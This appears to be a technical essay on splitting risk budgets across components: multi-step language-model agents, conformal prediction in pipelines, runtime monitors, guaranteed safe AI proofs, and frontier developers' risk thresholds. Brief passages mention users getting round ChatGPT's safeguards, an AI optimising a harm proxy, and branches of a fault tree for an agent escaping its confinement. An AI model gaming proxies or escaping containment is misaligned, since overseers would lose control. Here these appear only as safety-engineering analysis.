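The composition theorems work because the designer supplies the randomness. The Census Bureau knows the standard deviation of its noise because it chose that value, and it draws new noise for every count. Engineers can't choose how often fog blinds one camera or two at once, so they have to estimate both rates from experience.

The privacy bound also holds for every possible dataset, so VaultGemma would have the same epsilon if Google had trained it in the same way on medical records. But a failure probability holds only for its operational domain. A network's errors are systematic, so a single image that it gets wrong makes its worst-case failure probability 1, and a bound that covered every possible input would therefore be useless.

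Once a figure is public, later calculations with it cannot increase the privacy loss unless they use the confidential data again. The harm from a perception error, by contrast, depends on how the planner and brakes respond to it.

Epsilon is also easier to guarantee because it limits a change in probability, not the probability itself. Suppose Anna has a 1% chance of being refused insurance if her record is left out of a study. With an epsilon of 0.1 and a delta of zero, including her record can raise that chance to at most about 1.1%. The study's designer can guarantee this limit without knowing the 1%, but a safety engineer needs to know the underlying probability of failure.

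## Pipelines of language models: dividing an error budget across steps

An AI agent that fixes a bug or books a trip may take a hundred steps, such as reading a file, running a program and deciding what to do next. In private training, the designer chooses the noise and so knows how much privacy each step loses, but nobody chooses how often an agent's steps fail. If each step independently has a 1% chance of failing, and any failure spoils the task, the agent succeeds on 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of its hundred-step tasks and fails on about 63%. The union bound only shows that the failure rate is at most 100 × 1%, or 100%, which is true of any failure rate.

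The union bound becomes useful again when the total is small. Keeping task failures to 10% means each of the hundred steps can fail at most 0.1% of the time. Assuming independence would raise that limit only to 0.105%, so the union bound is barely stricter. Making every step ten times more reliable is hard, and so is verifying it, which takes about 3,000 failure-free trials per step at 95% confidence.

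### Errors that cluster or get corrected

In 2023 the AI researcher Yann LeCun applied the same calculation to the tokens that a language model writes one after another, and concluded that such models are doomed on long outputs. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, an unreviewed preprint, object that token errors are neither independent nor equally likely everywhere. They cite a measurement that only about 9% of tokens in ordinary text depend on distant context. These key tokens, such as factual claims and logical operators, carry most of the risk, while the rest get easier to predict as the text grows. If $k$ of $n$ tokens are key, the chance of a correct output is roughly

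$$(1-e_{key})^k\,(1-e_{non})^{n-k}$$

where $e_{key}$ and $e_{non}$ are the error rates for key tokens and for the others. With 9 key tokens in 100, a 1% error rate on each and no errors elsewhere, the output is right 91% of the time, and the union bound gives a useful limit of 9%.

That improvement comes from making fewer errors in total. If the average stays at 1% per token and all the errors fall on the 9 key tokens, each of those fails 11% of the time and the output is right only 35% of the time, slightly less often than before. So the objection depends on whether the number of key decisions grows more slowly than the task. Arbuzov and colleagues think it does, and that it may even level off, but they call their account "a synthesis, not a derivation". Nobody has measured $k$ and both error rates together on one benchmark.

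When errors cluster, fewer tasks may contain any, even if the average error rate stays the same. Errors can cluster because a model that makes one wrong claim may then write a whole passage consistent with it. If errors come in runs of ten, a 1% error rate means about one run per thousand steps, so only about 10% of hundred-step tasks contain a run.

Models also correct themselves. If an agent repairs nine out of ten mistakes before they do damage, its rate of lasting errors falls to 0.1% per step, which meets the 10% budget. However, that repair rate needs its own evidence, and an agent can't take back a payment or restore a backup it has deleted. Arbuzov and colleagues studied tokens and leave the connection to agents' steps for later work. Their argument gives good reason to doubt the 63% figure, but it doesn't provide a limit to use instead.

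### Moving risk to the steps that need it

Robot planners also divide a failure budget over time, and they don't have to divide it equally. Ono and Williams (2008), in *An Efficient Motion Planning Algorithm for Stochastic Dynamic Systems*, limit the probability of failure over a whole trip, such as the chance of any collision. By the union bound, the robot meets this limit if the collision probabilities of the individual time steps add up to no more than the limit. Equal shares would be safe but wasteful, because a robot far from any obstacle uses hardly any of its share. Taking a risk also helps more in some places than in others. In Ono and Williams's example, a race car can turn a corner faster by taking a more challenging path.

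In iterative risk allocation, the planner finds the best route for the current shares of the risk budget, then checks at which steps the risk limit constrains the route. It moves some of the unused risk from the other steps to these steps and finds the best route again. *Stochastic Data-Driven Predictive Control with Equivalence to Stochastic MPC* (2023) describes a version that repeats this until the result stops improving noticeably.

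Suppose a robot has a 1% risk limit for a trip of ten steps, so each step starts with 0.1%. Nine steps cross open floor and use only 0.01% each, while the tenth passes a corner. Moving the unused risk to the tenth step raises its share to 0.91%. If the error in the robot's position follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 cm, the robot can now pass 24 cm from the corner instead of 31 cm, and the limit for the trip is still 1%.

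Ono and Williams tested their algorithm on planning the depth of an underwater vehicle. They report that it was much faster than earlier methods and came closer to the best possible plan. *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* describes a later planner that lets the user state the total acceptable risk, such as a less than 0.001% chance that a trip fails.

The method works because the planner has a model of how the vehicle drifts, so it can calculate the risk of a route before taking it. Developers have no comparable model of when a language model will make a mistake, so they need another way to keep each step within its share of the error budget.

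### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that limits a step's error rate without explaining its errors. Suppose a language model sorts messages into categories. The developer takes 99 messages whose categories are known and that the model was not trained on. The developer scores each one as one minus the probability the model assigned to the correct category, so worse predictions get higher scores.

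For an error rate of 10%, the developer uses the 90th lowest score as a threshold. Given a new message, the program outputs every category whose score is at or below the threshold. This set may contain one category, several or none. The step makes an error, called miscoverage, when the set leaves out the right category.

The guarantee depends on exchangeability, meaning that the old messages and the new one would have been equally probable in any order. The new message's score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it falls within the lowest 90 at least 90% of the time. With $n$ examples and an error rate of $\alpha$, the threshold is the $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$-th lowest example score, where the brackets mean rounding up. Independent draws from one unchanging source are exchangeable, but messages from a new group of customers may not be exchangeable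 with the old ones.

If a developer calibrates three steps separately at a 10% error rate, the union bound guarantees only that all three sets are right at least 70% of the time. To guarantee 90%, the developer can divide the 10% error budget equally and calibrate each step at 3.3%. The lower error rate raises the threshold, so the sets tend to get larger, and whoever has to choose between the categories has more work to do. Each step also needs more calibration examples, at least 29 for a 3.3% share and at least 999 for the 0.1% share in a hundred-step task. With fewer examples, only a set containing every category satisfies the guarantee.

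### Li's two-step pipeline

In an August 2026 preprint that has not been peer-reviewed, Li tested the equal split on software that watches a computer network for intruders. A language model first sorts traffic into five categories, such as normal traffic or a denial-of-service attack, which floods a machine with requests. It then chooses among four variants of the attack. Li used six openly available models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and two public datasets, one for denial-of-service attacks and one for probing, in which an attacker scans a network for weak points. Li split a 10% error budget into 5% for each step and counted the chain as failing on a case if either step's set of labels left out the right one.

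Both sets contained the right label in 92.7% of cases on average. The rate ranged from 89.4% to 96.2% across the twelve combinations of model and dataset, and only the lowest fell below 90%. That result doesn't contradict the guarantee, which applies only to the average over possible calibrations.

The test behind this figure included only attacks of the type that the second step handles, so it didn't count false alarms on normal traffic. Li also dropped a third dataset because none of the six models learned to tell its attack variants apart.

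Nearly every set contained either one label or none, so most failures were empty sets, which a program can detect and pass to a human analyst. When Li instead followed only the model's best guess at the first step, the chain succeeded in 94.3% of cases, 1.6 percentage points more than with the guaranteed procedure, but no theorem backs this alternative. Giving either step 70% of the error budget never beat an equal split. The two steps were about equally hard, so the reason for giving one component a larger share in the robot example did not apply.

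### What an audit of joint failures gains

If the two steps sometimes fail on the same cases, the chain's failure rate is lower than the sum of the steps' rates, but a team needs an audit to claim the lower rate. The team runs the finished chain on new cases with known answers, counts the cases where either step fails, and calculates the highest failure rate consistent with that count at 95% confidence. The table gives Li's averages over the twelve combinations.

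| Evidence | Failure rate of the chain |
|---|---|
| Equal split, no audit | At most 10% |
| Separate audits of the two steps | At most 10.6% |
| Separate audits plus an audit of the overlap | At most 9.9% |
| Direct audit of the whole chain | At most 8.6% |
| Rate observed in the tests | 7.3% |

The direct audit improves on the equal split by 1.4 percentage points. It also bounds the failure rate of the particular chains that Li calibrated, which the equal split doesn't. If the steps come from suppliers who share only their separate results and an estimate of the overlap, nearly all of the 1.4-point gain disappears, because each of the three estimates needs its own safety margin.

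A small audit can be worse than none. Li's direct audit first used about 400 cases from one dataset and 110 from the other, and gave an average limit of 12.4%. The 8.6% figure came from 3,500 and 1,376 cases. Even with those, the limit was below 10% for only seven of the twelve combinations: all six on probing and one of the six on denial of service. On denial of service, the two steps failed almost independently and the true failure rate was close to 10%, so any improvement on 10% was small and hard to detect. Under a cautious formula in Li's paper, a team would need about 2,400 cases to show that a chain's failure rate is below 10% if the true rate is 5%, and about 60,000 if it is 9%.

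Li also found that a badly designed task can create overlap. In an earlier version, the second step's label merely renamed the first step's category. The two steps had a correlation of 0.78, and accounting for it seemed to cut the chain's estimated failure rate by 37%. With a real second task, the average correlation was 0.298 and the estimated reduction was 14%. Using a different model for the second step barely changed the correlation, so the correlation came from cases hard for every model.

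### Three or more steps

With three steps, pairwise overlaps are not enough, because the chain's failure rate also depends on the probability $t$ that all three fail on the same case:

$$P(\text{chain fails}) = S_1 - S_2 + t$$

Here $S_1$ is the sum of the three failure rates and $S_2$ is the sum of the three pairwise overlaps. In Li's example of three components that each fail half the time, $t$ can be anything from 4% to 27%, so the same pairwise data are consistent with any overall failure rate from 73% to 96%.

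The range is much smaller when failures are rare. Suppose three steps each use their full 3.3% failure budget and every pair has a correlation of 0.298. Each pair then fails together on about 1.1% of cases, and the chain fails on between 6.8% and 7.9%. Li extrapolates to 6.8% for a three-step chain, which is the lowest value possible under these assumptions, and warns that it is not a guarantee. The safe figure is 7.9%, the 10% total minus two of the three pairwise overlaps.

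A team with records of all three steps on the same cases doesn't need pairwise data, because it can count the cases where at least one step failed. Li did not test chains longer than two steps, so we don't yet know how much overlap they have.

All these bounds also require new cases to resemble the old ones. Li's classifiers missed the right category every time on the other dataset's traffic because of their thresholds. One model had assigned such high probabilities on its own dataset that the threshold for including a category in the set was 98.8%. On the new traffic, it never assigned the right category more than 86.6%. Li could test only the first step this way, because the two datasets have different attack variants.

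### Calibrating the whole chain at once

A team that controls every step can avoid dividing the budget. *PASC* (Kotte, 2026), another unreviewed preprint, runs each calibration case through the whole chain and keeps only its highest score. Conformal prediction then uses these scores to set one threshold for all the steps. Every step's score is within the threshold exactly when the highest one is, so the single-step guarantee extends to the whole chain, however the steps' failures depend on each other. With a total budget of 10% and three steps that always failed together, this method would let each step fail 10% of the time, while an equal split would limit each to 3.3%.

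Joint calibration requires the raw scores of all the steps on the same cases, and a single threshold makes sense only if the scores are on comparable scales. A team can't use the method if suppliers share only a certificate or a record of passes and failures. A team that replaces one step also has to recalibrate the whole chain, so the method loses much of the convenience of component budgets. Li recommends Kotte's method where a team can use it and intends the audits for chains where it can't.

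Kotte tested the method on a chain that finds names in news text, matches them to entries in a knowledge base and assigns each entry one of 18 types. With a 10% error budget, joint calibration achieved 96.4% joint coverage, compared with 93.4% for the equal split and 86.5% when each step had the full 10%. Its coverage was 82% in the fifth of cases where the first step was least confident and 100% in the rest.

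The theorem is sound, but the experiment supports it only weakly. With 1,000 calibration cases and no tied scores, average coverage should be between 90% and 90.1%, so 96.4% is surprisingly high. Tied scores could explain that, but not the result for a 20% budget, where coverage was 76.6% instead of at least 80%. Kotte suggests that the method works best with moderate budgets. But the theorem applies to large ones too, so the shortfall must come from chance or from something in the experiment that violates the theorem's conditions.

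A bigger problem is how Kotte defines the scores. Each one measures the model's uncertainty about its own top answer, without comparing that answer to the correct one. A confident mistake would therefore count as covered, and the coverage figures would show how often the model was confident at every step, not how often it was correct at every step. This also makes it hard to interpret Kotte's finding of 100% coverage on text from Twitter and Wikipedia, which is the opposite of what Li found on unfamiliar data.

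### Two frameworks that claim to compose

*CENTRY*, an unreviewed preprint by Bonny Banerjee and Geetha Raju, applies the equal split to a monitor that watches an AI system in use. The system's data, hardware and model each have a ceiling on their risk. A valid proof using the union bound shows that all the ceilings hold together with high probability, but it assumes the monitor can estimate the chance of each breach with a known maximum error.

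This requirement is hard to meet. In the earlier example with shares of 1 in 10,000, the monitor's maximum error can't exceed 1 in 10,000, because the controls must keep every estimate below its share by at least that error. Nobody can check the error directly, because Banerjee and Raju treat the component risks as hidden quantities that the monitor infers from the system's behaviour. Even if engineers could see every breach, they would need about 30,000 observations with none to show at 95% confidence that the breach rate is below 1 in 10,000.

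The guarantee for the whole system also assumes a limit $\varepsilon$ on the extra risk from interaction. Suppose the ceilings on expected harm are $1 million, $2 million and $3 million. If $\varepsilon$ is $500,000, the system's expected harm stays below $6.5 million. If the data and the model together can cause harm that neither would cause alone, $\varepsilon$ might have to be $50 million, and the theorem would still hold but its limit on the system's harm would be useless. Banerjee and Raju acknowledge that engineers may have to estimate the interaction in complex systems instead of assuming that it is small. They therefore prove that the ceilings all hold at once, given a good enough monitor, but assume that the ceilings limit the harm from the whole system.

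Karim, Sitharaman and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk*, mean something weaker by composition. (The name of their code repository suggests that they prepared the work for a 2026 conference, but that doesn't show that it passed peer review.) They describe a failure as a path through seven layers: physical state, sensors, data, computing, actuators, environment and timing. Each path gets a score

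$$\frac{F \times R_i \times E \times S \times A}{K}$$

The factors in the numerator are the threat's frequency, how easily it can reach the system, how easily an attacker can exploit it, its severity, and how far it spreads. $K$ is the probability of catastrophe without safety controls divided by the probability with them.

In one example, a warehouse robot's corrupted sensor reading leads to bad data, a late decision, a missed stopping deadline and an unsafe movement. In the model, controls reduce the chance of catastrophe within 0.75 seconds from about 77% to 51%, so $K$ is about 1.5. The path's final score is about 2.6 million. Karim and colleagues say that the scores have no unit of loss and are useful only for comparisons.

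Their composition theorem states that any valid path has a well-defined score if all its factors have values. The proof substitutes the values into the formula. Engineers can use the same formula for a warehouse robot and a bank's software agent, but the theorem doesn't limit how often either one fails. It also covers only one path at a time. If a robot has ten paths to a collision, a risk budget needs a limit on the probability that at least one of them occurs.

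The catastrophe probabilities used to calculate $K$ would be more useful for this than the scores. If engineers knew how often each path begins and how often it then ends in catastrophe, they could multiply the two rates and add the results across paths, as in a fault tree. For example, if each of the ten paths begins on 1 mission in 100,000 and then ends in catastrophe 51% of the time, the union bound limits catastrophes to 5.1 in 100,000 missions. The engineers would need evidence for both rates, and the sum would cover only the paths they had listed.

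## Guaranteed safe AI: bounds proven against a model of the world

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes building a mathematical model of an AI system's surroundings and proving that the system rarely or never does harm in that model, instead of listing failure paths one by one. Its seventeen authors, who include Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, doubt that testing alone can give enough confidence in a powerful system. They point out that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safety measures within a day of its release.

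The guaranteed safe AI proposal adds three components around an AI, which can itself remain a black box. A world model describes what could happen after each of the AI's actions, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the AI meets the specification in the world model, or bounds the probability that it does. One example in the proposal is a system that screens orders for synthetic DNA. Its world model relates molecular structures to disease, its specification requires the system to reject sequences that someone could use to make a pathogen, and its verifier checks that the risk from each accepted sequence stays below a set bound.

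Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers on a scale from 0 to 10, and only the top three levels are strong enough for their purposes. At level 8, the verifier can calculate how much it has not yet checked. At level 9, it gives a true upper limit on the probability of failure, and at level 10, a person can also read and check the proof. Red-teaming, in which people or programs search for inputs that cause harm, ranks below level 8 even when it is automated and thorough.

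### Where the total limit enters

The specification sets the total acceptable risk. It is supposed to express "societal risk criteria", ideally chosen collectively. For example, a country might set a maximum yearly frequency for accidents of each size. The verifier calculates a number between 0 and 1 for the AI in the world model, and the system passes if that number is in the permitted range. Outsiders can then dispute the limit or the assumptions without understanding the network.

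But the number describes the model, and people live in the world. If the system does harm, then either it violated the specification within the model, or the world did something the model excludes, or the specification failed to count the harm. By the union bound,

$$P(\text{harm}) \le P(\text{violation in the model}) + P(\text{model wrong}) + P(\text{specification wrong})$$

Suppose the limit on failure probability is 10 in 100,000 per year. A developer might allocate 2 to violations of the specification within the model, 5 to errors in the model and 3 to errors in the specification. The verifier can establish only the first share. Even a proof that reduced it to zero would leave the other 8, which need evidence from outside the proof.

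Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for the second term. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ per step, a system that is provably safe in the model is safe in the real world for $n$ steps with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. With one step per second and an $\epsilon$ of one in a million, the guarantee drops to 37% in under twelve days. Keeping the probability of a model error to 1% over a year would require an $\epsilon$ of about one in three billion. Confirming that rate at 95% confidence by observation alone would take about 300 error-free years.

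One proposal is to deploy a system for a limited time and verify it again before it continues, which makes each proof easier. The risks of successive periods still add up over a year, so shorter periods reduce the total only if engineers find and correct errors in the model of the world along the way.

### Contracts for a network that nobody specified

Proving anything about a whole system at once is hard, so Dalrymple and colleagues want to break the proof into obligations on components. Engineers usually do this with assume-guarantee contracts. An experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along a taxiway shows how such a contract works and the difficulty that arises when one component is learned.

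A camera on the aircraft photographs the taxiway. A network called TaxiNet uses each picture to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its angle to that line, and a controller then steers left, right or straight ahead. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the centre line and point within 35 degrees of the line's direction.

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, divide this system in two. $M_1$ is the controller and the aircraft's motion, which engineers can describe exactly, at least in simplified form. $M_2$ is the camera and the network. With $P$ for the safety limits and $A$ for an assumption about the network's readings, the contract rule is

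$$\frac{\langle A, M_1, P\rangle \qquad \langle \text{true}, M_2, A\rangle}{\langle \text{true}, M_1 \,\|\, M_2, P\rangle}$$

The first statement above the line means that the controller and aircraft stay within the limits whenever the readings satisfy $A$. The second means that the camera and network always produce readings that satisfy $A$. If engineers prove both, they have proven that the combined system always stays within the limits, so they have no probabilities to add.

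$A$ is hard to find because TaxiNet, like other learned components, has no complete written specification. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore derived the assumption from the rest of the system. They let the readings take any value and used a program to trace every way the controller's steering could then lead to a failure. The program worked back from each failure to the reading that made it unavoidable and ruled that reading out. The result is the weakest assumption that guarantees safety, because it permits every sequence of readings that keeps the aircraft safe.

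In the coarsest version there are three positions and three headings, so nine possible readings. When the aircraft is right of centre and pointing right, three of the nine are safe:

- right of centre and pointing right, which is correct
- right of centre and pointing straight ahead
- at the centre and pointing right

Two of these are wrong, but all three make the controller turn left, which is the only safe command. The network therefore has to meet a looser requirement than being correct, and engineers can test this requirement on single images.

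Păsăreanu and colleagues call proving the second statement infeasible because they can't model the camera and everything that might appear in front of it. They instead use a version of the assumption as a monitor, which halts the system as soon as a reading violates the assumption. The monitor has 7 states, compared with 99 for the model of the controller and aircraft, and a model-checking program confirmed that the monitored system never exceeds the limits.

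The monitor receives only the network's readings, not the aircraft's true position. In the simulation, the readings are enough to determine that position because the aircraft starts from a known place and responds to each command in exactly one way. If a real aircraft skidded on a wet taxiway, it would no longer be where the monitor's logic implied, and the proof would not apply.

Improving safety this way also reduces availability. The probability that the monitor halts the aircraft approaches 1 as the journey gets longer, although more slowly with a more accurate network. A halt in the wrong place could also be a hazard that needs its own share of the budget, as with the false braking command in Pai's sign detector.

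### Replacing the network with its error rates

The same group also asked how often the system would fail without such a monitor. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) replaces the camera and network with a table of probabilities. To fill in the table, the researchers ran TaxiNet on 11,108 images whose true positions they knew and counted its mistakes. When the aircraft was pointing straight ahead, for example, the network correctly reported the heading 67.5% of the time, reported a left heading 30.4% of the time and a right heading 2.1% of the time. At each step, the simulated network draws a reading from the table, the controller chooses a command and the aircraft moves.

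Păsăreanu and colleagues present the failure probabilities as graphs, but they also published the model, and its first few moves are simple enough to calculate by hand. If the aircraft starts on the centre line and pointing straight ahead, nearly all the risk of leaving the taxiway within three moves comes from one route. First, a misreading makes the controller turn right, which happens 26.6% of the time. The aircraft is now right of centre and pointing right, and the controller should turn left, but 19.9% of the time it continues straight ahead. On the third move it repeats this mistake with a probability of 17.2%, and the aircraft leaves the taxiway:

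$$0.266 \times 0.199 \times 0.172 \approx 0.009$$

That is about 0.9%. The researchers then added a guard that rejects an image when the network's internal activity resembles activity that previously accompanied large errors. The guard accepted 82.1% of the images, and heading accuracy on those was 76% instead of 70%. With the guard, the same three-move calculation gives about 0.4%.

All these calculations draw each reading independently, like Pai's calculation for twelve images of one sign, but real misreadings may persist from one image to the next. Suppose the network reports that a centred, straight aircraft is pointing left. The controller turns right, and if the same misreading occurs again, it turns right again and the aircraft exceeds the 35-degree limit. In the model, the aircraft exceeds the limit within two moves about 1% of the time. If that misreading always lasted for two images,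 the aircraft would exceed the limit about 26% of the time, with no change in the network's accuracy on a single image.

The guard has the same weakness. It takes another picture after each rejection and stops after ten rejections in a row, which would happen about 3 times in 100 million if the pictures were independent. Pictures taken in fog look much alike, so they aren't independent and ten rejections in a row are more likely.

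The error rates are also only estimates from a sample. Păsăreanu and colleagues tried to calculate confidence intervals for the whole system, but their software couldn't get beyond three moves in two hours. They left out mistakes that never occurred in the data, which made little difference in the one case they could check. Such mistakes could still happen, though. The network didn't report a position right of centre for any of the 398 images taken from far to the left, but a sample of that size can't exclude an error rate of about 0.75%.

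### Bright and dark taxiways

A single table of error rates combines results from all the conditions in which the pictures were taken. In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) split Boeing's images into bright and dark ones. The network got the heading right 91.25% of the time in bright light and 53.87% in the dark. They then calculated the probability that the aircraft strays too far from the centre line during two stretches of 20 steps each.

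| Lighting of the two stretches | Starts centred and straight | Starts near the centre | Starts far to the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% | 9.9% | 21.5% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% | 37.1% | 45.2% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% | 57.0% | 45.5% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% | 69.4% | 61.3% |
| All images mixed together | 30.7% | 46.2% | 39.9% |

These are worst cases, in which the aircraft has up to a 10% chance of starting somewhere other than the stated place. The mixed figure of 30.7% is ten times too high for a sunny day and little more than half the true figure for a night. The order of light and dark stretches also matters, probably because a dark stretch tends to leave the aircraft off centre at the start of the next one.

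Even 3% in 40 steps is far too high for an airliner. Watson and colleagues are illustrating a method on an experimental system, with a coarse model of its motion, so the figures don't predict how a finished product would perform. The method is useful mainly because it shows where the risk is, so a manufacturer could restrict this system to daylight or focus its effort on night images.

Watson and colleagues also derive a rule for journeys whose conditions nobody knows in advance, which works like a contract between one stretch and the next. Each stretch assumes that the aircraft's position on entry is within certain limits. It guarantees an error probability of at most $\epsilon$, and that an aircraft that has not failed meets the same limits when the next stretch begins. If every type of stretch satisfies this contract, then over $k$ stretches in any order

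$$P(\text{error}) \le 1-(1-\epsilon)^k$$

If $\epsilon$ is 3%, the total failure probability over ten stretches is at most 26%. But $\epsilon$ has to cover the worst type of stretch, so one dark section of taxiway determines $\epsilon$ for all of them. Like Levy and Perl's list of conditions, the rule also leaves out any type that nobody thought to include.

### Objections to a model of the world

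A taxiway is among the simplest environments, whereas Dalrymple and colleagues hope eventually to cover AI systems that affect whole societies. They discuss several objections to this goal.

One objection is that the world is too complex to model accurately enough. Proponents of guaranteed safe AI reply that a model can include its own uncertainty, which weakens the guarantee accordingly. They also argue that an AI can only be a serious danger if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, in which case the world must be predictable enough to model. This second reply is weaker than it looks, because an AI needs to predict the consequences of only one harmful plan, while a guarantee has to cover every such plan.

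The best reply from proponents of guaranteed safe AI is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. They are right, and this would help a regulator a great deal. But stating an assumption doesn't make it more likely to hold, so the share of the risk budget assigned to the world model still needs evidence to support it.

People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that an accurate model of human behaviour might itself be a generally intelligent AI. They suggest that the model should instead allow a range of behaviour, with a proof that covers all of it. Mobileye takes a similar approach in its planning rules, assuming only that other drivers stay within certain limits. This works for a pedestrian, who can't exceed a certain speed, although allowing a wide range of behaviour might force the car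 to crawl past every bus stop. The approach seems much harder to apply to a chatbot, because hardly any advice is provably safe if the model allows readers to do anything with it.

Specifying harm is difficult too. Developers can substitute something measurable that usually accompanies harm, but an AI that optimises against the substitute may find cases where harm occurs without it. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that most other approaches also need a formal statement of what the AI should do, and that AI could help by proposing specifications and looking for flaws in them. They add that safety can be easier to define for a whole system than for a part. For example, "don't hit anyone" is easier to formalise than "recognise a pedestrian". The taxiing study derived its network's requirement from a safety requirement for the whole system.

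The last objection is that verification takes too much effort, since proving even simple properties of software is highly specialised work. Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI to do most of this work. Nobody would have to trust the AI that finds a proof, because a few hundred lines of ordinary code can check it. They also expect each new system to take less effort to verify once good specifications and tools exist.

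### What ARIA is funding now

Dalrymple initially led the main public test of these ideas, a programme at ARIA, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. An earlier version of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* gives the programme's budget as £59 million and emphasises how little research had gone into quantitative safety guarantees for AI. The programme's aims included building a common language for world models and specifications, with a platform to check proofs, and funding a dedicated team to develop the AI that the method needed.

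ARIA cancelled the main competition for that team in late 2025, shortly before applications closed. ARIA (2025) said it would probably have selected no one, because it now expected ordinary progress in frontier AI to supply many of the necessary abilities. This supports the reply about the effort that proofs require, but it doesn't address the objections about modelling society, because better provers don't help determine whether a model is accurate.

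The programme has since moved towards narrower targets. Nora Ammann has taken over from Dalrymple. ARIA expected the first applications to be in cybersecurity and microelectronics, and is now spending £22 million on eight projects to test whether AI can help produce proofs for software and hardware in everyday use, including code that runs on millions of Android devices.

The change of direction fits the Singapore Consensus, a June 2025 statement of research priorities, which judged that strong quantitative assurance for frontier AI systems was out of reach with the methods of the time. Proving properties of software is far easier than proving properties of society, because software has well-defined inputs and its specification can require, for example, that a program never read memory it doesn't own.

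A proof of this kind would establish that code matches its specification, but would not by itself limit the probability of harm. It could still cover one component of a risk budget. Some of ARIA's projects concern software that confines AI agents, and the fault tree for an escape would have a branch for bugs in that software. A proof could reduce the probability of that branch to almost zero. The tree would still need branches for a flawed specification, faulty hardware, and an employee who gives the agent a password.

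## Frontier AI developers: risk thresholds and layered safeguards

A proof can almost eliminate one branch of a fault tree, but someone still has to decide how much total risk is acceptable. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to do this for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. Each company would set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately reduced. They could define these thresholds using the model's capabilities, its safeguards, estimates of its risk, or other measures.

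Only a limit on risk itself could serve as the total that a risk budget divides among components. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) calls such a limit a risk threshold and defines it by the likelihood and severity of harm. A capability threshold, by contrast, is a level of ability at which a developer must add safeguards before going further. At the time, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published capability thresholds, but companies did not appear to have clear limits on the risk they would accept.

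### Severity in numbers, acceptance in words

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) covers the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to losses above $1 billion, in a single incident. OpenAI reports that it estimates the probability and severity of harm from cyberattacks, from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and from loss of control over a model. It deploys a model only if the risk left after safeguards is within "acceptable levels", with "appropriate safety margins", but its rules for accepting risk don't attach a probability to those levels.

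OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines "High" capability as the ability to amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" capability as the ability to open new ones. Under the *Preparedness Framework* itself, OpenAI must have "sufficiently minimized" the risks of a High model before deploying it, and a Critical model also needs safeguards during development. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules.

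Public bodies have not set a numerical limit for acceptable risk. The US standards agency NIST recommends that organisations define their own "risk tolerances", but Koessler and colleagues note that it offers little guidance on how. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also leaves developers to set their own criteria for acceptable risk, normally as tiers of capability. OpenAI's governance framework is partly designed to satisfy this code. For AI systems classed as high-risk, the EU's AI Act requires both the remaining risk from each hazard and the overall remaining risk to be acceptable. This has the form of a risk budget, but the Act gives no figure for either risk.

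Without figures, nobody can check whether risks that are acceptable individually are also acceptable in total. Suppose a developer judges the yearly risk in each of four categories to be low. If "low" means 1 in 10,000, the union bound limits the total risk to 4 in 10,000. If it means 1 in 100, the total could be as high as 4 in 100.

Copying a number from another industry doesn't settle what the risk threshold should be either. Koessler and colleagues found that most regulators seem to have copied their limits from other industries, and many allow an individual a 1 in a million yearly risk of death. But limits for accidents that kill many people vary enormously, as the table shows.

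| Activity | Harm | Acceptable probability |
|---|---|---|
| British nuclear plants | Death of a member of the public | 1 in a million per plant-year |
| British transport of dangerous substances | 1,000 deaths | 1 in a million per year |
| Swiss fixed installations and tunnels | 1,000 deaths | 1 in 100 billion per year |
| OpenAI's frontier models | Over 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident | "Acceptable levels" |

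The British and Swiss limits for 1,000 deaths differ by a factor of 100,000. A regulator could instead weigh harms against benefits, as maritime regulators do. They used airline revenue to measure aviation's benefit, calculated the benefit per death, and applied the same ratio to shipping. Revenue would be a poor measure for AI because it may not reflect benefits such as fundamental scientific advances.

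A regulator that sets a limit on total risk does not have to divide it among types of harm. US regulators used to limit the risk from a rocket launch to 30 in a million for each of three hazards: debris, toxic gas and blast. They replaced these limits with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, close to the old sum of 90 in a million. A launch with a risk of 60 in a million from debris and 5 in a million from each of the other hazards would have exceeded the old debris limit but meets the new combined limit. An AI developer could also use a single limit if it measured the risks from cyberattacks and biological attacks in a common unit, such as deaths.

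### From a risk limit to a capability limit

Koessler and colleagues mainly propose that companies use risk thresholds to set capability thresholds, much as US nuclear regulators use safety goals to judge which requirements plants need. A company would first choose an acceptable level of risk, then model how an AI system's abilities could lead to harm, and finally find the level of ability at which the risk becomes too high. The researchers don't think companies can estimate AI risk well enough to base release decisions on a risk threshold alone.

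The modelling step resembles probabilistic risk assessment, the fault-tree method that nuclear engineers use. Wisakanto and colleagues proposed a version for AI in 2025, and the organisation SaferAI has built risk models. The probabilities in such models can come from past incidents, further modelling or expert judgement. Frontier AI has had few incidents, so most of the probabilities depend on modelling and expert judgement.

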